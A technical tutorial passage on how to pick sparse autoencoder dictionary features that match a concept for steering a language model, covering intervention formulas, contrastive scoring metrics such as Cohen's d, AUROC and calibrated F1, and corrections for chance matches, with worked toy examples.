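# How to find the dictionary features that correspond to a concept you want to control

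## What a dictionary feature is and when it matches a concept

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a language model as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a feature. Many features track things that people have words for, such as a city, a programming error or the French language. Steering means strengthening or weakening a feature while the model runs, which can change what the model writes.

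Steering requires choosing features first. Public dictionaries hold between about sixteen thousand and a million features each, and SAE training does not tie any feature to a particular human concept. Here, a concept means whatever a person wants to control, together with the written definition and labelled examples that specify it.

### The activation vector

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes every token through a stack of layers. Between layers, the model holds a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. In Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, this list has 4,096 numbers. Each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it to the vector. The running total is called the residual stream.

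The vector at a token carries information only from that token and earlier ones. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, illustrate this with two sentences, "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". Both sentences start with the same words, so no feature can distinguish the two meanings at "bar". A search limited to that word would miss a feature for pubs.

Single neurons, the units that each output one number, mostly don't represent single concepts. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and one concept often spreads over many neurons. The usual explanation is superposition. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 exactly perpendicular directions but vastly more nearly perpendicular ones, so a model with more concepts than dimensions can give each concept its own nearly perpendicular direction, with some interference between concepts. Each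 coordinate then holds a share of many concepts. Superposition is a hypothesis, and SAEs are based on it. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) did find that features are not just relabelled neurons. For 82% of the sampled features, the best-matching neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation of 0.3 or less.

### Encoding and decoding

Write **x** for the activation vector. The encoder gives each feature *i* a weight vector **w**ᵢ and a bias *b*ᵢ, and computes the feature's activation, a non-negative number for how strongly the feature is present at that token:

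$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder gives each feature a direction **d**ᵢ and rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum, leaving a reconstruction error **e**:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i, \qquad \mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$$

Training reduces the squared error while penalising activity, so that only a few features are active at once. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries with up to 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance of the activation vectors. Newer dictionaries use different gates. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) sets a feature's value to zero if it is below a threshold learned for that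 feature. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) keeps only the 50 or 100 largest activations.

As a toy example of the arithmetic, suppose the activation vector has two numbers, the dictionary has three features, and the decoder bias is zero.

| Feature | Encoder weights **w** | Bias *b* | Decoder direction **d** |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "dog" | (1, −0.75) | −0.5 | (1, 0) |
| 2, "sea" | (−1, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) |
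| 3, "French" | (0, 1.25) | −1 | (0.6, 0.8) |

A token in a French sentence about a dog might have **x** = (5, 4). The dog feature's activation is 5 − 3 − 0.5 = 1.5. The sea feature gets −5 + 4 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0. The French feature gets 5 − 1 = 4. The decoder rebuilds 1.5 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.9, 3.2), and the error is (1.1, 0.8).

### Three ways to change the vector

The simplest intervention adds a multiple α of the decoder direction to the vector. The Qwen Team use this form, with a negative α to suppress:

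$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Clamping instead fixes the feature's activation at a chosen value *c*. Templeton and colleagues split **x** into reconstruction and error, replace *f*ᵢ by *c* in the reconstruction, and put the error back. Everything except the edited term cancels:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{f_i \to c} + \mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} + (c - f_i(\mathbf{x}))\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

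Setting a feature to zero, one form of ablation, is the case *c* = 0:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Applied to the toy vector (5, 4), the three operations give:

| Operation | On "dog" (activation 1.5) | On "sea" (activation 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Add 3 times the direction | (8, 4) | (5, 7) |
| Clamp to 6 | (9.5, 4) | (5, 10) |
| Set to zero | (3.5, 4) | (5, 4), unchanged |

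Adding shifts every token by the same amount. Clamping brings the feature to the same level at every token, so it shifts tokens more where the feature was weak. Zeroing has no effect on tokens where the feature was already inactive, so an ablation can only test a feature on text that activates it.

If we zeroed the dog feature without restoring the error term, the later layers would receive (2.4, 3.2) instead of (3.5, 4), and some of the resulting change in behaviour would come from the dictionary's imperfection rather than from removing the dog feature. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) leaves the error term out and passes on only the edited reconstruction.

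In the best-known demonstration of clamping, from May 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model from Anthropic, and found a feature whose strongest activations were nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was active on text in several languages and on images. When they clamped it to ten times its maximum activation, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. Anthropic's post *Golden Gate Claude* described the result for a general audience. The feature is less specific than its name suggests, though. Templeton and colleagues had reported that it was also active, more weakly, on similar bridges and other tourist attractions, and *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objected that most of the text on which it is active has nothing to do with the bridge.

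### What "corresponds to" can mean

That dispute is partly about what it means for a feature to match a concept. A feature *detects* a concept if its activation is high where the text contains the concept and zero elsewhere. It *causes* the concept if raising it brings the concept into the model's output and lowering it takes the concept out. A selected set of features *covers* the concept if no unselected feature carries any part of it. Someone who reports finding "the feature for" a concept may have evidence for only one of these.

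A feature that detects a concept should be active only when the concept is present, and whenever it is present. Templeton and colleagues checked the first condition by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activating passages per feature on a scale from 0 to 3. They had more trouble checking the second, because it is hard to generate an unbiased sample of text about a concept. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, set a stricter standard for reasoning features. Such a feature must also stay inactive on text that uses phrases such as "therefore" without any reasoning, and stay active when the text is paraphrased with its logic intact. The same standard seems right for any concept that is usually expressed with particular words.

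Testing whether a feature affects the model's output takes a separate experiment from testing whether it detects a concept. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that was active on bugs in Python, C and Scheme but not on spelling mistakes in English prose, which is evidence of detection. They then clamped the feature to three times its maximum activation on correct code, and the model produced an error message for a bug that did not exist. When they clamped it to −5 times its maximum on faulty code, the model predicted the output that the code would have given without the bug. This feature therefore both detected bugs and affected the model's output.

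When a feature is active and what happens when you intervene on it need not match the same concept. The encoder alone determines when the feature is active, while the effect of an intervention depends on the decoder direction and how later layers process it. In the toy dictionary, the dog feature has decoder direction (1, 0) but encoder weights (1, −0.75), because its decoder direction overlaps with the French feature's. If the encoder used the decoder direction with the same bias, a purely French vector, 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.4, 3.2), would give a dog reading of 1.9. The negative weight cancels the overlap and brings the reading to zero. Jørgensen and Hansen treat the decoder direction, rather than the encoder weights, as the feature's representation, because an encoder has to distinguish its feature from all the others, while a decoder has to rebuild the vector. McDougall and colleagues start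 each encoder as a copy of the decoder and then let the two diverge during training.

Writing a feature can therefore change the encoder's readings for other features. Adding 3 units of "sea" moved the toy vector to (5, 7). For the new vector, the encoder gives a reading of 2 for the sea feature, while the dog feature falls to 0 and the French feature rises from 4 to 7.75.

Comparing a feature's encoder and decoder also can't show how much the feature affects the model's output. The standard training objective rewards an accurate copy of the activation vector but doesn't measure how the rest of the model uses it (McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned a few of their dictionaries with an extra term for the model's predictions). A direction can thus improve the copy while barely affecting the output. On two short prompts, Templeton and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.12 between how active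 a feature was and how much ablating it changed the model's answer. Arad and colleagues therefore separate input features, which mainly detect patterns in the text the model reads, from output features, which mainly promote particular words in the text it writes.

Amplifying a feature can visibly change the output even if the feature doesn't represent the concept. Ma and colleagues point out that a feature that detects the token "wait" may separate reasoning from other text very well, and amplifying it may make the model write "wait" more often and change its style, without the feature representing reflection or backtracking.

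Coverage is the most demanding of the three. A larger dictionary often divides a concept among many features. Templeton and colleagues found one "San Francisco" feature in their smallest dictionary and eleven in their largest. A concept may also have no feature of its own and exist only as a combination of features, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together pick out New York City. Clamping and ablation also leave unchanged whatever part of a concept is in the error term, because their formulas add the error back. Incomplete coverage may not matter much for amplification, since one strong feature can be enough to bring a concept into the text, but it probably matters a great deal for suppression.

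### Two questions that look alike

The Qwen Team divide the existing methods for matching features to concepts roughly by which of the two they start from. Contrastive methods start from a target property and compare feature activations on examples with and without it. Automatic interpretation methods start from the features and have a language model describe the text that activates each one.

If you start from a concept and look for a matching feature, you may not find one. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest dictionary. Researchers who start from the features don't run into this problem, because they can choose to report the ones that turned out well.

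Much of the published evidence on steering does not show how often a search succeeds for a concept fixed in advance. Jørgensen and Hansen scored features against the tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They dropped the pairs whose feature did poorly on a quick test of steering ability, then steered with the 50 best remaining matches, so tags without a good match dropped out of the result. In their main experiments, Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from each layer and counted how often the steered text contained the words that the feature's own decoder direction points to, so the target came from the feature. Templeton and colleagues stated that they had picked their introductory examples, including the Golden Gate Bridge feature, for having straightforward interpretations. These are sound ways to show that some features steer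 well, but a practitioner who starts with a concept needs to know how often a search will find a feature that steers it.

### The dictionaries people search

Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced on 19 December 2025, remains one of the broadest open collections of dictionaries. It covers three places in every layer of the Gemma 3 models. Neuronpedia (2026), an open-source site for browsing and steering features, hosts it along with *Qwen-Scope* and newer dictionaries that David Chanin trained on Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3.

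| Collection | Language models | Layers | Features per dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 (December 2025) | Gemma 3, five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, base and instruction-tuned | All | 16k and 256k; also 64k and 1m at four depths |
| *Qwen-Scope* (2026) | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7 to 35 billion parameters | All | 32k to 128k |
| Gemma 4 SAEs (June 2026) | Gemma 4, including E2B and 31B | Including layer 17 of E2B and layer 30 of 31B | 65k (E2B), 131k (31B) |

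Neuronpedia lets users search more than 64 million features for Gemma Scope 2 alone. That count includes features from transcoders, a related kind of dictionary that approximates the computation of one part of a layer instead of reconstructing the layer's activation vector. Each dictionary is specific to one place in one model, and its feature numbers don't apply to any other dictionary. A feature in the 16k dictionary of a Gemma 3 layer has no fixed counterpart in the 256k dictionary of the same layer, so changing the model, layer or width requires a new search.

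## Ranking features by comparing examples with and without the concept

A contrastive search scores each feature by how much its activations differ between texts that contain the concept and texts that don't, and the highest-scoring features become candidates. *Qwen-Scope* describes a version in which the score is a feature's average activation on a positive set minus its average on a negative or neutral set. The search takes little compute, because running the model once over each text gives the activations of every feature in the dictionary. Most of the work is in preparing the texts. The choice of score also matters, since two reasonable scores can rank the same features in opposite orders.

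A high score is evidence that a feature detects the concept, not that it causes the concept to appear in the output. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) proved in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that activations and outputs recorded on ordinary text do not, in general, determine how the output would respond to an intervention. An intervention can move the activation vector in a direction that ordinary text never does, and the recorded data contain no information about such directions.

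### Building the contrast set

The first step is to write a definition of the concept, which settles borderline cases before anyone labels them. If the concept is apologising, "I'm sorry, I sent the wrong file" clearly counts, but "I'm sorry for your loss" expresses sympathy, and "the roof was in a sorry state" has nothing to do with regret. A definition such as "the speaker expresses regret for something the speaker did" excludes the last two. Without a definition, two people could label the same texts differently and end up with different "apology" features.

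Any difference between the two sets, such as length, topic, format or author, can produce a difference in activations. Matched pairs remove many of these differences. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Wang, Xu et al., 2025) paired a safe and an unsafe answer to the same question. *SAIF* (He, Zhao et al., 2025) looked for features that respond to an instruction, such as a request to translate into French, using 800 pairs of the same text with and without the instruction. Pairs can still share an accidental property. When *SAIF* used a single instruction sentence throughout, the resulting steering vector barely worked for a reworded instruction. It therefore used six versions of each instruction, varying the grammar and the language, and looked for features that were active at similar levels across all six.

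Guo and colleagues measured how much unmatched examples distort the comparison. They grouped prompts by task, answer and length in tokens, and compared activations only within each group. When they pooled the groups, differences between groups typically accounted for most of the association between a feature and the model's output, so the pooled analysis would mostly have measured which answer a prompt called for and how long the prompt was.

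Negatives also need to be hard enough. A feature that detects the word "sorry" separates apologies from cooking recipes perfectly. A hard negative lacks the concept but shares its words, style or subject. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark for steering and concept detection, had a language model produce hard negatives in four steps:

1. List phrases related to the concept.
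2. Keep the phrases that have more than one meaning.
3. For each, pick a meaning that the concept does not cover.
4. Write a response that uses the phrase in that other meaning.

For apologising, the phrases might include "sorry", "pardon" and "regret", and the hard negatives might describe a sorry-looking garden, a presidential pardon and an investor's regret at selling too early. This recipe only produces hard negatives that share words with the concept. Those that share its subject or style need another source. Someone might write an account of a mistake by a person who doesn't regret it, or a courteous letter confirming an appointment.

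Wu and colleagues put hard negatives only in their evaluation set. Their training set, which they also used to select SAE features, had 144 examples per concept, half positive and half negative. The positive and negative examples differed in ways unrelated to the concept. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive responses, while the Gemma model they planned to steer wrote the negative ones. The positives also came from the concept's own genre (text, code or mathematics), while the negatives came from all three genres, with 70% from text. A feature for code in general would therefore score well for a programming concept.

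A classifier that uses only word counts is an easy way to check whether vocabulary alone separates the examples in a contrast set. In Wu and colleagues' evaluation, one such classifier did about as well as the selected SAE features (0.914 against 0.917, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). On a set like that, a feature could score high by detecting only vocabulary.

You can also search without any negative examples. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) starts with "consensus" features, which are active across a batch of examples, then tries each candidate's decoder direction as a steering vector and keeps the best. Some of these candidates will be active on nearly any text, so the steering trials alone have to separate the useful features from the rest.

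Labels that people made for another purpose often omit concepts that appear in the text. In the Stack Exchange data that Jørgensen and Hansen used, a post tagged "PhD" and "applications" may mention Europe in passing. A Europe feature should be active on that post, but the tags make it count as a false positive. Jørgensen and Hansen expect the opposite error, a tag for a topic that the post never mentions, to be rarer. Labels on whole texts also don't show where the concept occurs, and an apology may take up only six tokens of a 300-token email.

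### Reading the prompt or the generated text

A feature can be active because the model has just read an apology or is writing one. In *CorrSteer*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025) argue that a search for steering features should use activations on the tokens the model generates. They say that activations on the prompt reflect how the model processes its input, while activations on generated tokens are closer to what produces the output. For example, a customer's complaint may activate features for anger and late deliveries, while features for apologising may become active only in the reply.

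CorrSteer needs no hand-built positive and negative texts. The model answers a set of questions, each answer *j* gets an outcome score *y*ⱼ (correct or incorrect, for example), and the method computes the Pearson correlation between each feature's activation *z*ᵢ and the outcome:

$$r_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z_i, y)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(z_i)\,\mathrm{Var}(y)}}$$

It then adds the decoder directions of the features with the highest correlations, scaling each by the feature's average activation on successful answers. One variant uses the best feature in the model, and another uses the best feature from every layer. A third starts with one feature per layer and drops those that don't improve performance on validation questions.

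Using one feature per layer, Cho and colleagues raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 2B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, from 52.2% to 55.5%. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the refusal rate rose from 46.6% to 73.8%. The HarmBench figure comes from 108 examples and had a standard deviation of 8.8 points over five runs. The MMLU gains do not seem to come mainly from better formatting. Accuracy was still 55.1% when they removed the features for punctuation, code syntax and similar structure, which they had selected in 11 of 25 layers.

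Steering also made the model refuse more harmless prompts. In a test of different steering strengths, it refused 2.4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest without steering and 21.9% at the default strength. The compared examples seem to be missing a needed contrast. If the outcome only records whether the model refused a harmful request, the ranking can't separate features for refusing harmful requests from features for refusing anything. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused would serve as hard negatives.

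The argument for using generated text is plausible, but the evidence is not very direct. Cho and colleagues report that three earlier selection methods improved when switched to generated tokens. They also cite an experiment on ways of combining activations over tokens, but it compares combining rules and does not compare prompt tokens with generated ones.

Wang and colleagues give the model a question with a ready-made answer and read the activations on the answer's tokens. This keeps the examples in matched pairs, though the model might never have written those answers itself. For detecting apologies in incoming emails, the prompt is the right place to read the activations.

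### Combining activations over tokens

Each text has one label but an activation at every token. Consider two features on a text of eight tokens:

| Activations | Maximum | Mean | Share of tokens active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 8, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 8 | 1 | 12.5% |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The maximum ranks the first feature higher, the share of tokens ranks the second higher, and the mean treats them as equal.

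Ma and colleagues use the maximum because it keeps the strongest response and depends less on text length and repeated cues. Length still has some effect, since a longer text has more chances to contain a high value. If the negatives are much longer than the positives, a good feature can look worse than it is.

Taking the mean activation over all tokens underrates features for concepts that occur briefly. A feature with activation 10 on the six tokens of an apology in a 300-token email has a mean of 0.2, which is lower than that of a feature with activation 0.5 on every token. In Cho and colleagues' comparison on HarmBench, the model refused 44.6% of requests without steering, 67.5% when steered with the maximum, and none when steered with the mean. The two rules gave identical results on multiple-choice tasks because the mean and maximum are the same when the answer is a single token. Cho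 and colleagues attribute the mean's failure on HarmBench to averaging, which dilutes sparse signals. However, CorrSteer also uses the mean or maximum to set the steering strength, so this experiment does not show how much of the drop in refusals came from choosing worse features.

Jørgensen and Hansen count the share of tokens on which a feature is active and predict the concept when that share exceeds a threshold, which they vary from 5% to 95%. This method suits topics that run through a whole post, such as baseball. It would miss the apology in the 300-token email, because the apology's six tokens are only 2% of the text. *From Black Box to Controller* (2026) instead counts active tokens across all the positive or negative texts together. Long texts then carry more weight, and a feature that is active throughout one long text can look the same as a feature that is active briefly in many.

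### Scoring one feature at a time

Suppose someone has 100 texts with apologies and 100 without, and takes each feature's maximum activation in each text. A feature "fires" on a text if this maximum is above zero. The figures below are invented.

| Feature | Positives on which it fires | Negatives on which it fires | Mean on positives (standard deviation) | Mean on negatives (standard deviation) |
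|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 5 | 4.0 (2.0) | 0.1 (0.5) |
| B | 100 | 95 | 12 (5) | 7 (5) |
| C | 30 | 0 | 1.5 (2.5) | 0 (0) |

Feature A could represent apologies. Feature B could represent polite language, which is present in nearly every text but stronger in apologies. Feature C could represent formal apologies from companies.

**Mean difference** subtracts the average activation on negatives from the average on positives:

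$$\Delta_i = \bar a_i^{+} - \bar a_i^{-}$$

B ranks first with a score of 5.0, ahead of A with 3.9 and C with 1.5, even though B fires on 95 of the negatives. The score depends on the feature's scale, so features with large activations tend to rank higher.

**Frequency difference** ignores strength and compares how often a feature fires, giving A 0.85, C 0.30 and B 0.05. He and colleagues use a variant for matched pairs. For each feature they compute the share of the *N* pairs in which the feature fires with the instruction and does not fire without it:

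$$C_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[a_{i,n}^{\text{with}} > 0 \text{ and } a_{i,n}^{\text{without}} = 0\right]$$

This score is the fraction of pairs in which the feature switches on, without subtracting the pairs in which it switches off. A feature that switches on in 30% of pairs and off in another 30% therefore scores 0.3, even though its frequency difference is zero.

In their Steering Target Atoms (STA) method, Wang and colleagues keep only features that pass both tests, with a mean difference of at least α and a frequency difference of at least β. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, A and C would pass and B would fail. Which features pass depends heavily on the thresholds. In their main safety experiments, Wang and colleagues set both thresholds at the top 35% position, a loose filter, and combined all the passing features into one steering vector.

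**Cohen's *d***, the main score that Ma and colleagues use, divides the mean difference by the pooled standard deviation, a measure of how much the activations vary within the two sets:

$$d_i = \frac{\bar a_i^{+} - \bar a_i^{-}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}, \qquad s_{\text{pooled}} = \sqrt{\frac{(n_{+}-1)(s_i^{+})^2 + (n_{-}-1)(s_i^{-})^2}{n_{+}+n_{-}-2}}$$

This removes the effect of scale and puts A first with 2.68, followed by B with 1.00 and C with 0.85. C ranks last because its positives mix zeros with high values, which makes the standard deviation large compared with the mean. For yes-or-no labels, the Pearson correlation that CorrSteer uses ranks features in the same order as Cohen's *d*, so CorrSteer's novelty is in which tokens it uses to compute the score.

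**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random positive has a higher activation than a random negative, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_i = P(a_i^{+} > a_i^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(a_i^{+} = a_i^{-})$$

Wu and colleagues select the feature with the highest AUROC on their training examples. C scores 0.65, with 0.30 from the 30 positives on which it fires more strongly than on any negative and 0.35 from the 70 on which it ties with the negatives. A scores between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on how strongly it fires on its five negatives. B scores about 0.76 if its activations have a roughly bell-shaped distribution. AUROC uses only the order of the activations, so their scale does not matter. A feature for part of a concept cannot score above 0.5 + *p*/2 if it fires on a share *p* of the positives and on no negatives.

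Ma and colleagues checked their ranking against AUROC and the ratio of firing frequencies and got consistent results. The ratio is 18 for A, 1.05 for B and infinite for C, so it should be interpreted carefully when a feature fires on few negative examples.

**Mutual information** measures how much knowing a feature's activation reduces uncertainty about the label:

$$I(Z_i;Y) = \sum_{z}\sum_{y} P(z,y)\,\log\frac{P(z,y)}{P(z)\,P(y)}$$

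If *Z* records only whether the feature fires, the mutual information is 0.62 bits for A, 0.17 for C and 0.03 for B. B would score higher if *Z* also recorded how strongly the feature fires. Mutual information can detect relationships of any shape, but it has no sign, so a feature that fires only when there is no apology scores as high as one that fires only when there is.

SpARE, the method in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (2024), uses mutual information to rank features when the prompt contradicts what the model has memorised. The label is whether the model answers from the prompt or from memory. Within each layer, SpARE adds features from the top of the ranking until they account for a chosen share of the layer's total mutual information. Estimates of mutual information are never negative, so thousands of irrelevant features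 each add a little to the total, and the number of features SpARE keeps depends partly on this noise.

**F1** treats firing as a prediction that the text contains the concept. It combines precision, the share of firings that are correct, with recall, the share of positives on which the feature fires. In terms of true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN):

$$F1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

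The F1 scores are 180/195 = 0.92 for A, 200/295 = 0.68 for B and 60/130 = 0.46 for C. B's score is only slightly above the 0.67 that a feature firing on every text would get. B's F1 is inflated because half of the texts are apologies, a far higher share than in ordinary text.

**Calibrated F1**, which Jørgensen and Hansen use, replaces the share of positives in the data, π, with an assumed share, π₀. It does so by giving false positives a weight *w*, and it takes the best result over the thresholds τ:

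$$F1^{c} = \max_{\tau}\ \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

Jørgensen and Hansen set π₀ to 0.001. With half of the texts positive, each false positive then counts 999 times. If any firing still counts as a detection, A's score drops to 0.035 and B's to 0.002, while C's stays at 0.46, so C ranks first. In a million texts of which 1,000 contain an apology, A would fire on 900 of those 1,000 but also on 5% of the other 999,000, so fewer than 2% of its firings would be correct. C ranks above A once the assumed share of apologies falls below about one text in 41.

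| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 3.9 | **5.0** | 1.5 |
| Frequency difference | **0.85** | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Cohen's *d* | **2.68** | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| AUROC | **0.90–0.95** | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Mutual information (firing only, bits) | **0.62** | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| F1 | **0.92** | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Calibrated F1, π₀ = 0.001 | 0.035 | 0.002 | **0.46** |

Jørgensen and Hansen chose the low π₀ because π₀ = 0.5, which would weight both kinds of error equally, worked badly, not because their topics were that rare. They explain that if posts often mention topics that their tags omit, a good feature will have many apparent false positives. Penalising these heavily can still help, because when the maximum is taken over thresholds, a heavy penalty favours a high threshold. A post then counts only if the feature is active on much of it, which excludes posts that mention Europe once but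 keeps those about Europe.

Jørgensen and Hansen offer this as a hypothesis and support it with a simulation. They chose π₀ by hand, by inspecting steering results on some of the forums. In a later run, ordinary F1 also seemed to work well, possibly because they had raised the minimum number of posts per tag from 20 to 50. A very low π₀ may therefore be less important than it first appeared.

It also requires many negatives. C fired on none of 100 negatives, but its true firing rate on them could still be as high as about 3%. A single false positive would have cut its calibrated F1 from 0.46 to 0.05.

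The texts on which C fires can show whether it represents a sub-concept. If all 30 are formal apologies from companies, C matches a narrower concept than the one in the definition, so its low recall is not a fault. Someone who wants to suppress every apology may then need both A and C. It therefore seems sensible to compute at least one score that rises with recall and one that falls with false positives, and to read the examples for any feature that the scores rank differently.

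### Choosing features jointly

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) groups the mean difference, SAIF, STA and SpARE as versions of the same procedure, which scores each feature separately and keeps the top *k*. None of these scores accounts for what the other selected features already cover.

A sparse probe does. It is a classifier that predicts the label from all the feature activations at once, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to exactly zero. The usual form is logistic regression with an L1 penalty, where the labels *y*ⱼ are +1 or −1 and λ sets the strength of the penalty:

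$$\min_{\beta_0,\,\boldsymbol\beta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-y_j(\beta_0+\mathbf{a}_j\cdot\boldsymbol\beta)}\right)+\lambda\sum_i|\beta_i|$$

Features with non-zero weights become the candidates. A larger λ leaves fewer of them.

In the invented example, A misses 10 apologies. If C fires on those 10 and on 20 others, then predicting an apology whenever A or C fires finds all 100, with an F1 of 0.98. Giving C a weight can therefore improve a probe's predictions. If instead C fires only on texts where A also fires, it adds little, and the probe will probably set its weight to zero. Every score in the table above is the same in both cases.

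An L1 penalty can also discard relevant features. When two features fire on nearly the same texts, it often keeps only one, and small changes in the data can change which one. A zero weight therefore doesn't show that a feature is unrelated to the concept. The elastic net, which adds a penalty on squared weights, tends to spread the weight over similar features instead. A weight's size also depends on the scale of the activations. A feature whose activations are ten times larger needs only a tenth of the weight for the same effect, so it makes sense to standardise the activations before comparing weights.

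Without a penalty, a probe with 16,384 inputs and 200 examples can nearly always separate the two sets perfectly, even if the labels were assigned at random. Its accuracy on the training texts therefore means little, and λ should be chosen by its performance on texts outside the training set.

### Chance matches among thousands of features

Scoring features separately does not avoid this problem. Suppose that none of a dictionary's 16,384 features has anything to do with apologies, and that someone tests each for a difference at the 1% level. About 164 will pass by chance. Any of them could look convincing alone, and someone who reads through them with apologies in mind will probably find some that seem to fit. The number may be somewhat lower because many features hardly fire on a small sample. With 100 texts in each set, a feature that fires on fewer than seven texts cannot reach the 1%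 level in an exact one-sided test.

Rankings by raw score have the same weakness, even without a statistical test. With 16,384 independent features that are unrelated to the label, the highest correlation would be about 0.4 by chance with 100 examples and about 0.06 with 4,000. Two of the features that Cho and colleagues selected for BBQ, a test of social bias, had correlations of about 0.43, which is strong evidence with thousands of examples but weak evidence with 100. Cho and colleagues give 100 as the smallest workable sample for CorrSteer and 4,000 as the number needed for stable results.

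Fewer examples may be enough for a vector that combines many features, because errors in individual features can average out. Wang and colleagues found that performance improved as the number of examples increased from 4 to 128, then levelled off.

The strictest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For an overall level of 1%, each feature must reach 0.01/16,384, or about 6 in 10 million. With 100 texts in each set, a feature that never fires on the negatives must fire on at least 20 positives to pass. C passes easily with 30, but a real feature for a rarer kind of apology would fail if it fired on fewer than 20.

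The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false discoveries among the selected features, rather than the chance of making any. The steps are:

1. Sort the *m* p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Choose a tolerable share of false discoveries, *q*.
3. Find the largest *k* for which the *k*-th p-value is at most *kq*/*m*.
4. Keep the first *k* features.

With *q* = 0.1 and 300 features kept, the p-value cutoff is about 0.0018. Out of 16,384 unrelated features, about 30 would fall below that by chance, which is 10% of the 300 kept. The standard guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or positively dependent, which may not be true for features in a dictionary.

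Shuffling the labels avoids most such assumptions. You randomly reassign the "apology" and "no apology" labels, rank all the features again and record the highest score, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. A candidate feature's original score should exceed nearly all of these highest scores. If the examples are matched pairs, you randomly swap the labels within each pair instead. Shuffling leaves the activations unchanged, so the test accounts for correlations between features.

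Cho and colleagues ran one version of this control. With shuffled labels, only one layer had any feature above their selection threshold, with a correlation of 0.038. Steering then lowered MMLU accuracy to 6.2%, and randomly chosen features lowered it to 6.3%. On the project page for *CorrSteer* (2025), they point out that this is far below the 25% expected from guessing. Arbitrary features evidently damaged the model's answers, so outperforming them shows little. The model's 52.2% accuracy without steering is a more informative baseline.

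Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, combined false-discovery control with a sparse probe. For each feature, the method generates an artificial copy, known as a knockoff. The copies have the same pattern of correlations as the real features but no connection to the label beyond what the real features already carry. A probe then receives both the real features and the copies, and each feature gets the statistic

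$$W_i = |\beta_i| - |\tilde\beta_i|$$

where β̃ᵢ is the weight of the copy. If a feature adds nothing, *W* is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many of the large positive values are false.

Enkhbayar applied this to positive and negative film reviews with Pythia-70M, a small open model. Of the 512 features tested, 129 passed at a 10% target, so about 13 of them may be false discoveries if the method's assumptions hold. One assumption is doubtful because Enkhbayar generated the copies from a Gaussian distribution, while SAE activations are mostly zero and never negative.

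Enkhbayar also concluded that the other 75% of the tested features were noise or spurious correlations. This does not follow, because a feature can also miss the threshold when the sample is too small or when its weight went to a similar feature. The method also needs more examples than features, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 of 32,768 features with the highest average activation. This removed over 98% of the dictionary before any test, possibly including rare but important features, as Enkhbayar acknowledges.

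Whichever correction someone uses, the selected features' scores are too high on average, because selection favours features that scored well partly by chance. Scoring them again on new examples gives a fairer estimate. Guo and colleagues selected features on 7,063 prompts, using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure within each task, and measured effects on 1,755 others. But new examples from the same source will repeat any systematic difference between the texts with the concept and those without it. If all the apologies are emails and all the other texts are news reports, a feature for emails will pass all of these tests. Some of the new examples should therefore come from a different source.

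## Finding features through descriptions written by language models

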